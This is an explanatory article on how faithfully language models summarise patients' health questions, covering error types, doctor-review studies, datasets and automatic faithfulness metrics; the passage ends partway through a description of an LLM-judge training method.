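# Unfaithful AI summaries of patients' health questions and whether human review catches them

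## What a patient question summary is and how it is used

A consumer health question is a health question that a patient or member of the public writes in their own words. A question summary is a shorter version, often one sentence, that should keep whatever the answer depends on. Language models now write these summaries, and a search system, another model or a clinician may then work from them. If a summary drops or changes what the person asked, the answer can be medically sound but fail to address their question.

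*On the Summarization of Consumer Health Questions* (Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman, 2019), a paper by two researchers at the US National Library of Medicine, gave the usual definition of a summary as a condensed question "expressing the minimum information required to find correct answers". One of its examples comes from a person with paralysis on the left side after a massive stroke. While searching the internet for help with recovery, this person kept finding a product called neuroaid, which seemed promising even though the person believed that the FDA (the US drug regulator) had not approved it. The message, about 70 words long, ends by asking whether the library knows anything about neuroaid and whether the FDA has approved anything that does help. The expert summary has eight words: "What are treatments for stroke paralysis, including neuroaid?"

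That sentence keeps most of the question focus, meaning what the person wants to know and about whom: the condition or drug, the kind of information sought, and the details that change the answer. But it omits that the writer wanted to know about approved treatments, so a list that mixed approved and unapproved ones would still answer the summary.

### Why the messages are hard to shorten

In *Semantic annotation of consumer health questions*, Kilicoglu, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2018) studied emails to the same library and found them long, misspelt and full of background, often with several questions in one message. One example opens "pls guide us". A woman staying with the writer has been coughing up blood. Doctors ran blood, sputum and CT tests in 2012 and found nothing, but a more recent report from Indonesia gave a diagnosis of active lung tuberculosis. The writer asks what to do for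 her, whether the disease is "contages", and whether the people staying with her need a test.

To shorten this email, a model has to recognise tuberculosis in the run-together string "TBINTHE", keep all three questions, and distinguish the patient from the people to be tested. Kilicoglu and colleagues' formal version of the email reduces the last question to a diagnosis of active lung tuberculosis and omits the household. Questions on someone else's behalf are common. In a Pew survey that the researchers cite, about half of online health searches concerned family and friends.

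It is also not obvious which details are background. Kilicoglu and colleagues treat the 2012 doctor's visit as irrelevant for finding an answer. It is irrelevant for finding a general page about tuberculosis, but a doctor advising the household might well want to know how long she has been coughing.

### How models do it

*Faithful Summarization of Consumer Health Queries* (Abrar, Oeshy and colleagues, 2025) describes two families of methods. Extractive methods copy important sentences from the source, while abstractive methods generate new phrasing. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman show an output of each kind for a message about third-stage kidney failure. The writer asked what to eat, whether drinking lots of water would help, and whether there was a book to explain the disease. One model copied the opening, "kidney failure 3rd stage what foods do i eat?", and so lost two of the questions.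 Another produced "what are the treatments for kidney failure?", which the writer had not asked. Copying keeps a summary close to the patient's words, though it can still leave things out. Current language models usually rewrite instead, which gives a shorter and more fluent sentence but allows more kinds of error.

Developers get a model to summarize patients' questions in one of two ways. In fine-tuning, they take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on questions paired with human-written summaries, adjusting its parameters to make each next word of the summary more probable. The model picks up the habits of the people who wrote the summaries, including what they tend to leave out.

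Prompting gives the model instructions, often with a few worked examples, without changing its parameters. In *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), the model is instructed to write the "single core question" in one third-person sentence of at most 15 words, without adding new information. None of the prompt's hard rules specifies a detail that the summary must keep. A model that followed the prompt exactly would have to drop two of the three questions in the tuberculosis email. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset and Benchmark for Consumer Healthcare Question Summarization*, tried a prompt that guards more directly against losing details. The model first lists the diseases, drugs, tests and symptoms in the message, then writes a summary that has to include them.

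### The datasets and their reference summaries

Both training and testing need reference summaries, which are written by people. Researchers score a model's output against them. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman built the first dataset of this kind, MeQSum, and Basu and colleagues built CHQ-Summ. Khan, Kamal and colleagues (2023) added one in Bangla in *BanglaCHQ-Summ*. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) introduced ArchEHR-QA in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*. They paired forum questions with real, de-identified hospital notes and lightly edited the posts to fit the notes.

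| Dataset | Source of the questions | Size | Who wrote the short versions | Average length of the short version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeQSum | Messages to the US National Library of Medicine | 1,000 | Three medical experts; a doctor checked every one | 10 words, from about 59 |
| CHQ-Summ | Yahoo! Answers | 1,507 | Six experts in medical informatics, two of them also in medicine | 13 words, from 177 |
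| BanglaCHQ-Summ | A public Bangla health forum | 2,350 | Five annotators with at least undergraduate education; a physician checked the test portion | About 42% of the original |
| ArchEHR-QA | Health forum posts | 134 | Two researchers, one a doctor, with a licensed clinician | 10.5 words, from 91 |

The last column reflects a disagreement about what a summary is for. MeQSum's experts had to make each question as short as possible while still retrieving correct and complete answers. CHQ-Summ's annotators also kept only the minimum. Khan and colleagues argue that this leaves out too much. They cite a CHQ-Summ example in which a person with chronic stress and a fear of choking had once gone four months without solid food, had tried antidepressants, and did not want pills. The reference summary asks about "possible non-drug treatments for chronic stress and anxiety", which they say allows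 only a generic reply. They told their own annotators to retain all medically relevant information. Both approaches are reasonable for different uses, since a short general question is enough to look up a page, but advising a particular person requires their history.

Expert reference summaries can also be wrong by their own standard. In another CHQ-Summ example, someone had read that vitamin B12 deficiency brings weight loss and poor appetite, had severe hunger pangs instead, and asked whether deficiency could still be the cause. The reference reads "Does Vitamin B12 deficiency cause weight loss and loss of appetite?", which the person had already read that it does. BART, a model that Basu and colleagues fine-tuned on the dataset, produced almost the same sentence. DeepSeek 7B, which they prompted without fine-tuning, produced the person's actual question, whether deficiency can occur "with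 hunger instead of loss of appetite".

Experts also word their summaries differently. When six CHQ-Summ annotators worked on the same 30 questions, they largely agreed on the main medical term and the type of question, but their summaries overlapped by only about half on a standard word-matching score.

### Three uses, and where someone could check

The oldest use of a question summary is as a search query. In *On the Role of Question Summarization and Information Source Restriction*, Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman (2019) examined how conciseness affects automatic answering of health questions, reasoning that stray details in a long message bring up irrelevant pages. Basu and colleagues found an uneven gain when they had people judge the search results for 30 questions. With the reference summary as the query, the average score of the top answer rose from 0.73 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to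 3, but the number of questions for which the search found at least one correct answer, complete or not, fell from 18 to 16. The person who asked the question is the natural one to check the query, provided the system shows them the summary before it searches.

A summary can also be given to a model that drafts an answer. In the ArchEHR-QA 2026 competition, as *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes, entrants turn a patient's message into a clinician-style question of at most 15 words, find the relevant sentences in a hospital note, and write an answer of at most 75 words. Hosen, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, chained these steps using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their script cuts off anything after the fifteenth word of the question. The model that writes the answer receives the short question, the selected sentences and the full hospital note,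 but not the patient's message. It can therefore recover a detail missing from the short question only if the note contains it.

One patient in this dataset described a "dull to deep pain" and listed trihexyphenidyl, thorazine and cocaine. The clinicians' reference question included the drugs. The system left them out and wrote "What are the potential causes of the patient's persistent chest pain?", although cocaine is a well-known cause of chest pain. This system ranked first in the competition at interpreting questions. Hosen and colleagues acknowledge the loss and warn that an imprecise short question can degrade every later step. When they searched the note with the short question instead of the full message, the share of selected sentences that were relevant rose from 51% to 61%, but the share of relevant sentences that the system found fell from 74% to 64%.

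In a chain like this, a clinician or the patient could compare the short question with the message before the search begins. An error is harder to notice for someone who sees only the finished answer, because the answer may fit the short question exactly even if that question misrepresents the message.

In the remaining use, a clinician reads the summary before the message or in place of it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) say in *FocusMed* that the summary should let doctors quickly grasp what a person wants. They also give a misleading example, in which a model they had fine-tuned in the ordinary way left out the drug methotrexate and turned a question about whether the drug was connected with the patient's symptoms into one about side effects in general. A clinician who has the original message can catch such a change by reading it, but this takes some of the time that the summary was supposed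 to save.

### What is in use today

The clearest example in routine use is Smart Conversation Topics, a British product from Accurx, which supplies messaging and online request forms to general practices. It puts a one-line AI summary of each medical request under the patient's name in the practice's inbox. According to Accurx's help page for the feature (Davies, *Inbox*), it has been on since November 2026 for practices that use the company's request form, Patient Triage, unless they opt out. The summary should give the main symptoms, how long they have lasted and whether they are getting worse, any relevant conditions or drugs the patient mentions, and what the patient is asking for.

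The summary is meant to help staff decide which requests to open first, and Davies tells them always to read the full request before making a clinical decision. If they do, a bad summary may delay someone's care without misdirecting it. Staff can correct the summary, mark it as unhelpful or report a safety concern, but patients can't because they never see it. Davies, in *AI at Accurx*, tells patients only that a member of the practice team "should still read your full request". A practice that opts out gets labels copied directly from the patient's answers, the simplest form of the extractive method.

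The summaries could reach many patients. Accurx had about 49% of the online consultation market in English general practice in February 2026, according to the public dashboard *Online Consultations in English General Practice*, although this figure does not show how many practices have the summaries switched on. Accurx is also preparing a phone assistant, which would turn a call into a structured summary in the same inbox, according to its *A reset moment for general practice*. Staff would need a recording or transcript of the call to check that summary.

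American products mostly do related jobs instead of summarising patients' questions. Epic (2025), a maker of electronic health records, listed its generative AI features in April of that year. Chart summaries and AI-written reply drafts, which a clinician may edit before sending, were already live, but the list contained no feature for shortening the patient's message. WashU, the university in St. Louis, explains that Epic's drafting tool reads the incoming message, looks at relevant parts of the record and writes a suggested reply, with no separate question summary for anyone to inspect. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, uses a language model to sort an endocrine clinic's messages by category. *Never terse, always on*, an article from the American Medical Association (AMA), describes a use closer to summarising, in which AI can help organise the issues in a very long message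 and a member of the care team always reviews the result.

At Vanderbilt Health, a hospital system in Tennessee, an AI assistant asks the patient follow-up questions and drafts a fuller message, which the patient can edit or discard in favour of the original wording. The patient therefore checks the AI's version before any clinician sees it, a step the Accurx inbox does not offer. The chained systems in the ArchEHR-QA competition are still experimental. Hosen and colleagues call theirs a research prototype that needs rigorous validation by health professionals before clinical use.

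### Faithful, medically correct and complete

A summary can be unfaithful, incomplete or medically incorrect. It is faithful if it contradicts nothing in the source and adds nothing that the source does not support. It is complete if it has no omissions, meaning missing details that would change the answer. It is medically correct if what it states or assumes is true, regardless of what the patient wrote.

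In an invented example, someone writes, "My mum is 71 and on warfarin. A neighbour says vitamin K tablets thin the blood too. Could she take those as well?" Warfarin is an anti-clotting drug, and vitamin K counteracts it, so the neighbour is wrong.

The summary "Can a 71-year-old woman on warfarin also take vitamin K tablets to thin her blood?" is faithful and complete. It is medically incorrect because it repeats the neighbour's mistaken claim that vitamin K thins blood, but it should keep that mistake because the answer has to correct it. The summary "Can an older woman take vitamin K tablets?" is faithful and assumes nothing false, but it is incomplete because it omits the warfarin, and the answer for a woman not taking warfarin may well be yes.

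The summary "Do vitamin K tablets counteract warfarin in a 71-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation?" is unfaithful, although it is complete and medically correct, because the message never mentions atrial fibrillation. Doctors often prescribe warfarin for this type of irregular heartbeat, but adding the diagnosis is an extrinsic error, a statement that a reader cannot infer from the source, whether or not it is medically true. An intrinsic error contradicts the source. For example, "Can a 71-year-old woman take vitamin K tablets instead of warfarin?" contradicts the message because the daughter or son asked about taking both.

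Researchers define these terms differently. Abrar and colleagues had a doctor call a summary faithful only if it was factually consistent and retained all critical information, so their definition of faithfulness includes completeness. Liu and colleagues use two separate scores. Faithfulness is the share of the summary's facts that the message supports, and coverage is the share of the message's facts that the summary retains. Coverage is stricter than completeness because it counts every fact in the message, including those that make no difference to the answer. A one-sentence summary of a long message can therefore score low on coverage even if it includes everything needed to answer the question.

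## What doctors find when they compare summaries with the original questions

To find out how often question summaries go wrong, someone has to read them next to the original messages. Researchers usually ask doctors to do this because the content is medical. Only a few studies have done it, and they tested models that newer ones have since replaced. When several doctors read the same summary, they often disagreed about whether it was acceptable.

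### The kinds of error

In *FAMESUMM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) categorized the errors that language models of the time made when summarizing consumer health questions, radiology reports, and Chinese doctor-patient conversations. Most of their examples come from the reports and conversations, but the same errors can occur in summaries of questions.

The simplest intrinsic error is a wrong entity, such as a name or a number. A 17-year-old gave his height as 176 cm, but it appeared in the summary as 1717 cm. That height is obviously wrong, but a wrong drug name or dose could look normal. A summary can also contain the right entities but connect them wrongly. One doctor advised a test for antibodies to mycoplasma, a bacterium that can cause pneumonia, and treatment with the antibiotic erythromycin if the result was positive. In the summary, this became advice to get checked for erythromycin.

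A summary that drops a negation reverses the meaning. One patient asked whether tests could detect pneumoconiosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling dust, during its latent period. The doctor replied that they could not, but the summary stated that they could. A summary can also turn a question into a statement. Another patient asked whether a condition, if poorly controlled, could cause cerebral palsy in the baby, and the summary stated that it could. This error would be less obvious in a summary of a question, which is normally still a question. For example, "Why does poor control cause cerebral palsy?" would assume the link that the patient was asking about.

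An added fact is called an extrinsic error. In one health question, someone described an outbreak of raised red sores on the back, shoulder and arms, with "raised bulbs of liquid", and asked about treatment. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, summarized this as a question about treatments for a skin infection caused by staphylococcus bacteria. The writer had not mentioned an infection. Blisters like these can have other causes, including shingles, which is viral, so the added diagnosis might be wrong as well as unsupported.

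Models also reuse stock phrases from their training data. For one X-ray, the reference summary noted signs of a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), but the model wrote "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process", a sentence common in the reports it was trained on. An earlier model seems to have done the same when it summarized the question about diet, water and a book as "What are the treatments for kidney failure?"

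Zhang and colleagues' last category is loss of specificity, as when a question about a vomiting baby becomes one about vomiting in general. They class this as an extrinsic error, but such a summary adds nothing to the message, so the error fits better under omissions.

These categories suit statements better than questions. One person who had tested positive for covid-19 asked how long to quarantine, how long they would be contagious, and when they could safely return to work. One model summarized this as a question about the incubation period, and another as a question about treatments. Both summaries named the right disease and stated nothing false about it, but an answer to either would not have helped this person. Zhang and colleagues rightly mark both as unfaithful. They present their own model's summary as a success, although it covers only returning to work and omits how long the person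 is contagious, which matters to anyone living with them.

*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) includes a list of errors developed with doctors. It gives omissions their own category, which covers missing claims, missing comparisons over time, and missing context that a reader needs to interpret a claim. In one example, a patient has MDS, a group of bone marrow disorders, and "cannot hold on to copper". The patient takes copper by mouth every day and gets more through a drip on five days a month, alongside the chemotherapy drug Vidaza. The doctors don't know why the levels stay low or whom to contact, and the patient wants to know where to get help. The model summarized this as "Where can I get help managing copper levels with MDS and current treatments?"

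The doctor who graded this summary recorded one error, the missing Vidaza, and rated the risk as low. The 15-word limit did not force the omission, since "Vidaza" is shorter than "current treatments". The summary also doesn't say that the copper is too low, an omission the doctor did not list. "Managing copper levels" could equally apply to someone with too much copper.

Aali and colleagues also include errors of certainty, in which a summary overstates or understates urgency, severity or confidence. In an invented example, a patient gets "a bit breathless on the stairs", and the summary asks about severe breathlessness. The opposite error would be to write only "breathlessness" for a patient too breathless to finish a sentence. Developers know about this problem. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) comes from the competition in which systems shorten patients' questions. Its prompt forbids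 adding words such as "low", "high" or "elevated" unless the patient used them, and requires the model to keep signs of urgency such as "emergency".

### How many summaries doctors accept

Zhang and colleagues reported errors in 47% of their sample. Only 100 of the 300 source texts were health questions, and they gave no separate count for those, so the figure can't be used as an error rate for question summaries. Stock phrases (18% of the sample) and added facts (14.5%) made up more than two thirds of the errors, and the examples of both in their list come from radiology reports. The researchers counted the errors themselves, without the doctors they recruited for a later test.

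Even the number of summaries is uncertain. Wrong relations accounted for 5.25%, which would be 15.75 summaries out of 300 but is exactly 21 out of 400. The other percentages also fit 400, so the researchers probably checked more than one model's summary for some of the texts.

The later test is more useful because it covers health questions separately. Three doctors read five systems' summaries of the same 100 questions, without knowing which system wrote each one, and marked any that were incoherent or unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues counted how many summaries at least two doctors accepted as faithful, and how many all three accepted. PEGASUS is a summarization model from Google, and CLIFF and FaMeSumm are methods of training it further to make its summaries more faithful.

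| System | Faithful according to at least two doctors | Faithful according to all three | Agreement between doctors (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60 | 37 | 0.47 |
| PEGASUS | 71 | 54 | 0.43 |
| PEGASUS with CLIFF | 70 | 59 | 0.65 |
| PEGASUS with FaMeSumm, simpler version | 73 | 60 | 0.50 |
| PEGASUS with FaMeSumm | 76 | 66 | 0.47 |

All three doctors found all 500 summaries coherent, so a reader could not have spotted the unfaithful ones by their poor writing. This was true even for GPT-3, although a majority of the doctors rejected 40 of its 100 summaries. The doctors noticed that GPT-3 added more unsupported information than the other systems, but the comparison puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage because the researchers had trained it on only ten examples of the task, while PEGASUS had 1,000.

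How the doctors' votes are counted changes the results about as much as which system wrote the summaries. With plain PEGASUS, a majority of the doctors rejected 29 summaries, but at least one doctor objected to 46. With the best system, those counts were 24 and 34.

Fleiss' kappa measures how much the doctors agreed beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Values between 0.43 and 0.65 are moderate to fairly good. Three other doctors, who judged summaries of the Chinese conversations, reached between 0.64 and 0.79. After finishing, the doctors in each group discussed their major disagreements, though each could keep their own opinion. If the published votes date from after this discussion, the doctors may initially have agreed less.

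A more recent result looks better but is harder to interpret. Abrar and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and asked one doctor to judge, yes or no, whether its English summaries kept all the critical information and whether they were factually consistent with the message. The doctor answered yes to both for 82% of the summaries.

Abrar and colleagues do not report how many summaries the doctor read or how they chose them. If the doctor read 50, a result of 82% would be compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 90%. They tested several versions of their system, including one that wrote three summaries and kept the one with the best automatic score, but they don't say which version the doctor judged. They also don't separate the 18% that failed into summaries with missing information and those with false information, which would call for different remedies.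 Because only one doctor judged the summaries, we can't tell whether that doctor was strict or lenient.

The 82% and FaMeSumm's 76% aren't directly comparable, so the higher figure doesn't show that summaries had improved. Abrar and colleagues used a stricter definition but required only one doctor's yes, and the two groups used different test questions. Together, the studies suggest that doctors found something wrong with roughly a fifth to two fifths of the question summaries these older models wrote, and with more if one objection out of three is enough.

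### Comparisons with summaries by experts

An error rate is easier to judge against how well people do the same job. *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024) compared summaries of patients' questions by OpenAI's GPT-4 with ones by experts. It also covered radiology reports and hospital progress notes. For the patients' questions, GPT-4 received worked examples and a limit of 15 words, and the expert versions were MeQSum's reference summaries.

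Five hospitalists (doctors who specialise in treating hospital patients) each read the same 100 questions with both summaries, in random order and without knowing which was which. They chose which summary captured the important information more completely, which contained less false information, and which contained less unimportant information. The researchers put the answers on a scale from −10 to 10, where positive numbers favour GPT-4. On patients' questions, GPT-4 averaged 1.6 for completeness and 0.6 for each of the other two measures. All three leads were statistically significant but small, and individual scores varied widely.

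GPT-4's summaries were about as long as the experts', so length does not explain why it scored higher on completeness. But MeQSum's experts had followed instructions to keep only what a search needed, whereas the hospitalists looked for clinically important information. An expert could therefore lose a point for cutting patient history that a search did not need.

A scoping review, *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, questions the title's claim because of the study's design and evaluation, and argues that a good summary has to suit a defined audience and purpose. The result for patients' questions is also limited because the hospitalists compared two summaries without deciding whether either was good enough. GPT-4's summary could be better than a poor expert summary and still leave out something vital.

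Van Veen and colleagues found fabricated information in 5% of GPT-4's summaries and 12% of the experts', but these figures combine summaries of patients' questions, radiology reports and progress notes. Their analysis of possible harm to patients left out the questions, so they did not estimate how often a bad question summary might hurt someone.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and no published study appears to have asked doctors to rate question summaries by the models that came out in 2026. The closest thing to such a study is that year's ArchEHR-QA competition, which automatically scored each short question for its similarity to one written by a clinician. Hosen and colleagues came first with an overall score of 31.2, just ahead of the next team's 30.8. They take their high score for similarity of meaning as proof that their system shortened messages without losing what the patients meant,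 but the system left cocaine out of a question about chest pain. Liu and colleagues, who published their question summarizer in 2025, also measured faithfulness with an automatic score.

Newer models probably make fewer crude mistakes like the height of 1717 cm. It's harder to guess whether they leave out fewer important details, because a 15-word limit forces any writer to drop something from a long message. The older models' error rates are a reason to check the newer models' summaries, but doctors would have to test the newer models to estimate how often they fail.

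### How far doctors agree

Aali and colleagues' MedVAL-Bench collection has the clearest evidence of disagreement. Twelve doctors graded 840 AI-written texts from six tasks, including Spanish translations of hospital notes and summaries of doctor-patient conversations. Of these, 120 were summaries of patients' questions from MeQSum, again limited to 15 words. Three doctors divided these summaries among themselves, compared each with the original message, listed its errors, and gave it one of four risk levels. They were to count an error only if it affected clinical understanding, decisions or safety.

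| Risk level | What should happen to the text | Share of the 120 question summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no risk | Use it without expert review | 38% |
| 2, low risk | Expert review is optional | 21% |
| 3, moderate risk | An expert must review it | 28% |
| 4, high risk | An expert must rewrite it | 13% |

These shares do not show how often models make mistakes when trying to write a good summary, because Aali and colleagues deliberately had models include errors in many of the texts to test automatic graders on a full range of errors. For each of these texts, they randomly chose how serious the model's inconsistencies should be, from none that mattered clinically to ones that could lead to unsafe decisions. The models did not always follow these instructions, and they also made mistakes that were not requested. The doctors did not know about the instructions and graded only what they read.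 In *MedVAL-Bench*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2026) warn users of the dataset that not all of the errors arose naturally.

Of the six tasks, question summaries had the smallest share at level 4 and the largest at level 3. A single short question has little room for a dangerous false statement, but it can easily be vague or slightly off target, which may be why so many ended up in the middle.

Aali and colleagues had more than one doctor grade 15 texts from each task to measure how well the doctors agreed. They used Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, and treated 0.80 as the threshold for reliable ratings. Alpha was 0.848 across all six tasks. It was 0.560 for question summaries and at least 0.830 for every other task.

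The 0.560 is based on only 15 summaries, so a few different grades could change it a good deal. The deliberate damage also probably made agreement easier, because some of the texts contained blatant errors that any doctor would mark down. Doctors might well agree less when grading ordinary summaries, most of which are neither perfect nor terrible.

The hospitalists in Van Veen and colleagues' study also differed. One scored all 100 pairs of question summaries as equal on correctness, while another gave GPT-4 an average lead of 2.0. Agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.67 for completeness, 0.31 for correctness and 0.21 for conciseness. These values describe the reliability of the five readers' average score. The standard conversion for five readers, R/(5 − 4R), puts the reliability of a single reader at about 0.29, 0.08 and 0.05. Many pairs may have contained no false information,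 which would lower the figure for correctness because intraclass correlation is low when there are few real differences to detect. Even so, one doctor's preference between two question summaries is weak evidence of which is better.

### Why they disagree

Doctors can confirm that a summary contradicts the patient's question by pointing to the patient's words. To judge an omission, they also have to imagine the answer and decide whether the missing detail would change it, and two competent doctors can imagine different answers. In the copper example, a doctor who would refer the patient to a blood specialist might not care whether the summary names Vidaza, since the specialist would ask. A pharmacist looking for drug interactions would need the name.

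Clinicians also disagree about which details matter in hospital summaries, which are much longer than one sentence. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians independently reviewed 250 possible omissions that a program had found in 25 AI-written accounts of hospital stays. At least one of them considered 141 of these clinically meaningful, but both did so for only 71, about half. A hospital summary has room for disputed details, but in a 15-word question, keeping one detail often means dropping another, so doctors who rank the details differently will want different questions.

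The intended use matters too, since advising a particular person takes more detail than finding a web page. Van Veen and colleagues acknowledge that even specialists looking at the same patient may want different summaries. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues report telling the doctors how the question summaries would be used. A doctor who thought a summary was for a search engine could reasonably accept it, even if a doctor who thought a colleague would use it to write a reply would reject it.

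Some disagreements begin with the patient's own wording. In one of Van Veen and colleagues' examples, the patient mentioned "diabetes and neuropathy", meaning nerve damage. GPT-4 kept the phrase, while the expert wrote "diabetic neuropathy", which makes diabetes the cause. The patient had not made that connection, and nerve damage has other causes, so a strict reader would call the expert's change an extrinsic error. Still, the expert was quite possibly right, and the more specific question might get a better answer. In another example, the patient asked about tests and where to get them. GPT-4 repeated this, while the expert widened the question to tests and treatments. The hospitalists preferred the literal version in some cases but not in others.

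Disagreement among doctors makes human review hard to measure, because a detection rate depends on which summaries count as unfaithful. Suppose a reviewer checked the 100 PEGASUS summaries and flagged exactly the 29 that most of Zhang and colleagues' doctors had rejected. By the majority's judgment, the reviewer caught every unfaithful summary. If one doctor's objection is enough, the reviewer caught 29 of 46, or 63%. A reviewer who flagged all 46 would have a perfect record under the single-objection rule but 17 false alarms under the majority rule.

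A workable standard would first state what the summary is for, since reviewers can't otherwise tell which details would change the answer. It would also score contradictions and additions separately from omissions. Reviewers can check for contradictions and additions by comparing the summary with the message, and should rarely miss them, so a low detection rate would be a clear failure. For omissions, several doctors should decide which details matter, and the results should show how many of them thought each missing detail did. A reviewer who overlooks a detail that all the doctors wanted kept has made a mistake, but one who overlooks a detail that only one doctor wanted may have a different view of the case.

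## How well automatic checks find the errors

Checking each summary against the original message takes doctors time, so researchers mostly score summaries with software. Older methods compare a summary with a reference summary or with the patient's message. Newer ones use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text or lists its errors. Researchers have compared only a few of these methods with doctors' verdicts on question summaries, and agreement was poor.

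### Scores that compare a summary with a reference

ROUGE, the most common score, counts the words that a summary shares with the reference. In ROUGE-1, precision is the share of the summary's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary. F1, which combines the two, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts.

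Suppose the reference is "Can I stop warfarin before surgery?" and a model writes "Can I start warfarin before surgery?" Five of the six words match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 5/6, or 0.83, although the model has reversed the question. The paraphrase "Should warfarin be paused for an operation?" keeps the meaning, but only one of its seven words, "warfarin", appears in the reference. Its precision is 1/7, its recall 1/6 and its F1 2/13, or 0.15.

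Other versions of ROUGE do no better here. ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of neighbouring words that both texts share, gives the wrong summary 0.6 and the correct one 0. ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that both texts have in the same order, gives the same scores as ROUGE-1.

Summaries written by people can also score low on ROUGE. *Question-Driven Summarization of Answers to Consumer Health Questions* (2020) gives an example in which two experts summarised the answers to the same health question. Both summaries were relevant, but their ROUGE-2 score was low, mainly because one expert focused on genetics and the other on family history. The reference summary may also be wrong. In the vitamin B12 example, where the reference question was about something the person already knew, ROUGE would give a higher score to the model that repeated the mistake than to the one that got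 the question right.

BERTScore compares words by meaning instead of requiring exact matches. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. BERTScore then computes the cosine similarity between the vectors for every word in the summary and every word in the reference. Precision is the average of each summary word's highest similarity to any reference word. Recall is the average of each reference word's highest similarity to any summary word, and F1 combines the two as before.

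The accurate summary now scores better because it gets credit for using "operation" for "surgery" and "paused" for "stop". The wrong summary still scores well because "start" and "stop" appear in similar contexts, which tends to give them similar vectors, and the other five words match almost perfectly.

### Scores that compare a summary with the message

A clinic has no reference summary for a new message, so a check in daily use has to compare the summary with the message itself. One approach uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. SummaC splits the message and the summary into sentences and runs the model on every pair. Its simpler version takes the highest score for each summary sentence and averages these scores. AlignScore is similar but compares each summary sentence with passages of a few hundred words, using a model trained on a wider mix of tasks,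 including paraphrase and question answering.

This approach suits patients' questions badly because a question is neither true nor false, so strictly speaking nothing implies it. SummaC also has trouble with summaries that draw on several sentences. In the invented message about warfarin and vitamin K, the mother's age and her warfarin are in one sentence, the vitamin K is in another and the request is in a third. The faithful summary combines all of these, so no single sentence supports it and SummaC could give it a low score. AlignScore can avoid this problem because most messages fit into one passage.

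QuestEval picks out names and nouns in the summary, generates a question about each one, and has a second model answer the questions from the source. The score depends on how well these answers match the summary. If a patient asks about stopping warfarin and the summary reads "Can I start warfarin before surgery?", QuestEval might generate the question "What does the writer want to start before surgery?" A model reading the patient's message could well answer "warfarin", which matches the summary, so QuestEval would miss the error. QuestEval also generates questions from the source and tries to answer them from the summary, which should help it detect missing details.

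### How closely the scores follow doctors

Zhang and colleagues compared three scores with their doctors' judgments of one system's summaries of 100 health questions. The third score, FaR, is based on medical terms. They used Spearman's correlation, where 1 means the score's ranking of the summaries is identical to the doctors' and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% intervals for a sample of 100.

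| Score | Based on | Correlation with doctors | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | Question answering | 0.067 | −0.13 to 0.26 |
| FaR | Medical terms | 0.171 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
| SummaC | Entailment | 0.312 | 0.12 to 0.48 |

Only SummaC clearly does better than chance. The correlations somewhat understate how well the checks work, because a correlation of 1 was impossible. If the doctors' verdict on each summary was a majority yes or no, with 76 yeses, even a score that ranked every faithful summary above every unfaithful one would reach a correlation of only about 0.74. Even allowing for that limit, SummaC is a weak guide to which summaries a doctor should reread.

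The same scores may be more useful for comparing whole systems, because scoring errors on single summaries partly cancel out in an average. FaR ranked the four PEGASUS-based systems in the same order as the number of summaries all three doctors accepted, though with only four systems that could be luck. QuestEval ranked CLIFF first, unlike the doctors.

Results from other kinds of text don't settle which method is best. In news summaries, *FEQA* (2020) found nearly the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' ranking. Question answering tracked human judgments of faithfulness most closely, while entailment mostly showed no significant relation to them. Question answering may do worse on question summaries because a ten-word question gives it little to ask about. Word overlap tracked faithfulness in a set of news summaries that mostly copied the source, but not in a set that mostly rewrote it. Question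 summaries usually rewrite the source.

Aali and colleagues compared automatic scores with doctors' risk grades on 190 radiology summaries and found correlations of 0.14 for BERTScore, 0.26 for ROUGE-L and 0.68 for AlignScore. The AlignScore result is encouraging, but many of those summaries contained deliberate errors, which are probably easier to detect than the ones models make by accident. For plain-language summaries of medical evidence, *FactPICO* (2024) reports overall correlations with human ratings of 0.24 for AlignScore, 0.29 for QuestEval and 0.475 for GPT-4. The correlation for Llama-2, a weaker language model, was only 0.055, so the quality of the check depends heavily on which language model does it.

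### Training a judge on damaged text

The simplest LLM judge is a model that a developer gives the source, the summary and a list of criteria, and that returns a verdict or a score, usually with reasons. Aali and colleagues trained models specifically to judge. Their training method, MedVAL, needs no doctors' labels because it generates its own examples of bad text.

GPT-4o first produces a clean output for a medical text, or takes the reference if there is one. It then writes a second version with a randomly chosen amount of damage, δ, set at 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, which correspond to the four risk levels that the doctors used. At 0.67, for example, the instructions call for inconsistencies that "could plausibly affect clinical interpretation". Next, GPT-4o acts as a validator, comparing both versions with the source and estimating the damage in each. If c is its estimate for the clean version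 and d its estimate for the damaged one, the consistency score is:

1 − [c² + (d − δ)² + (d − c − δ)²] / 6

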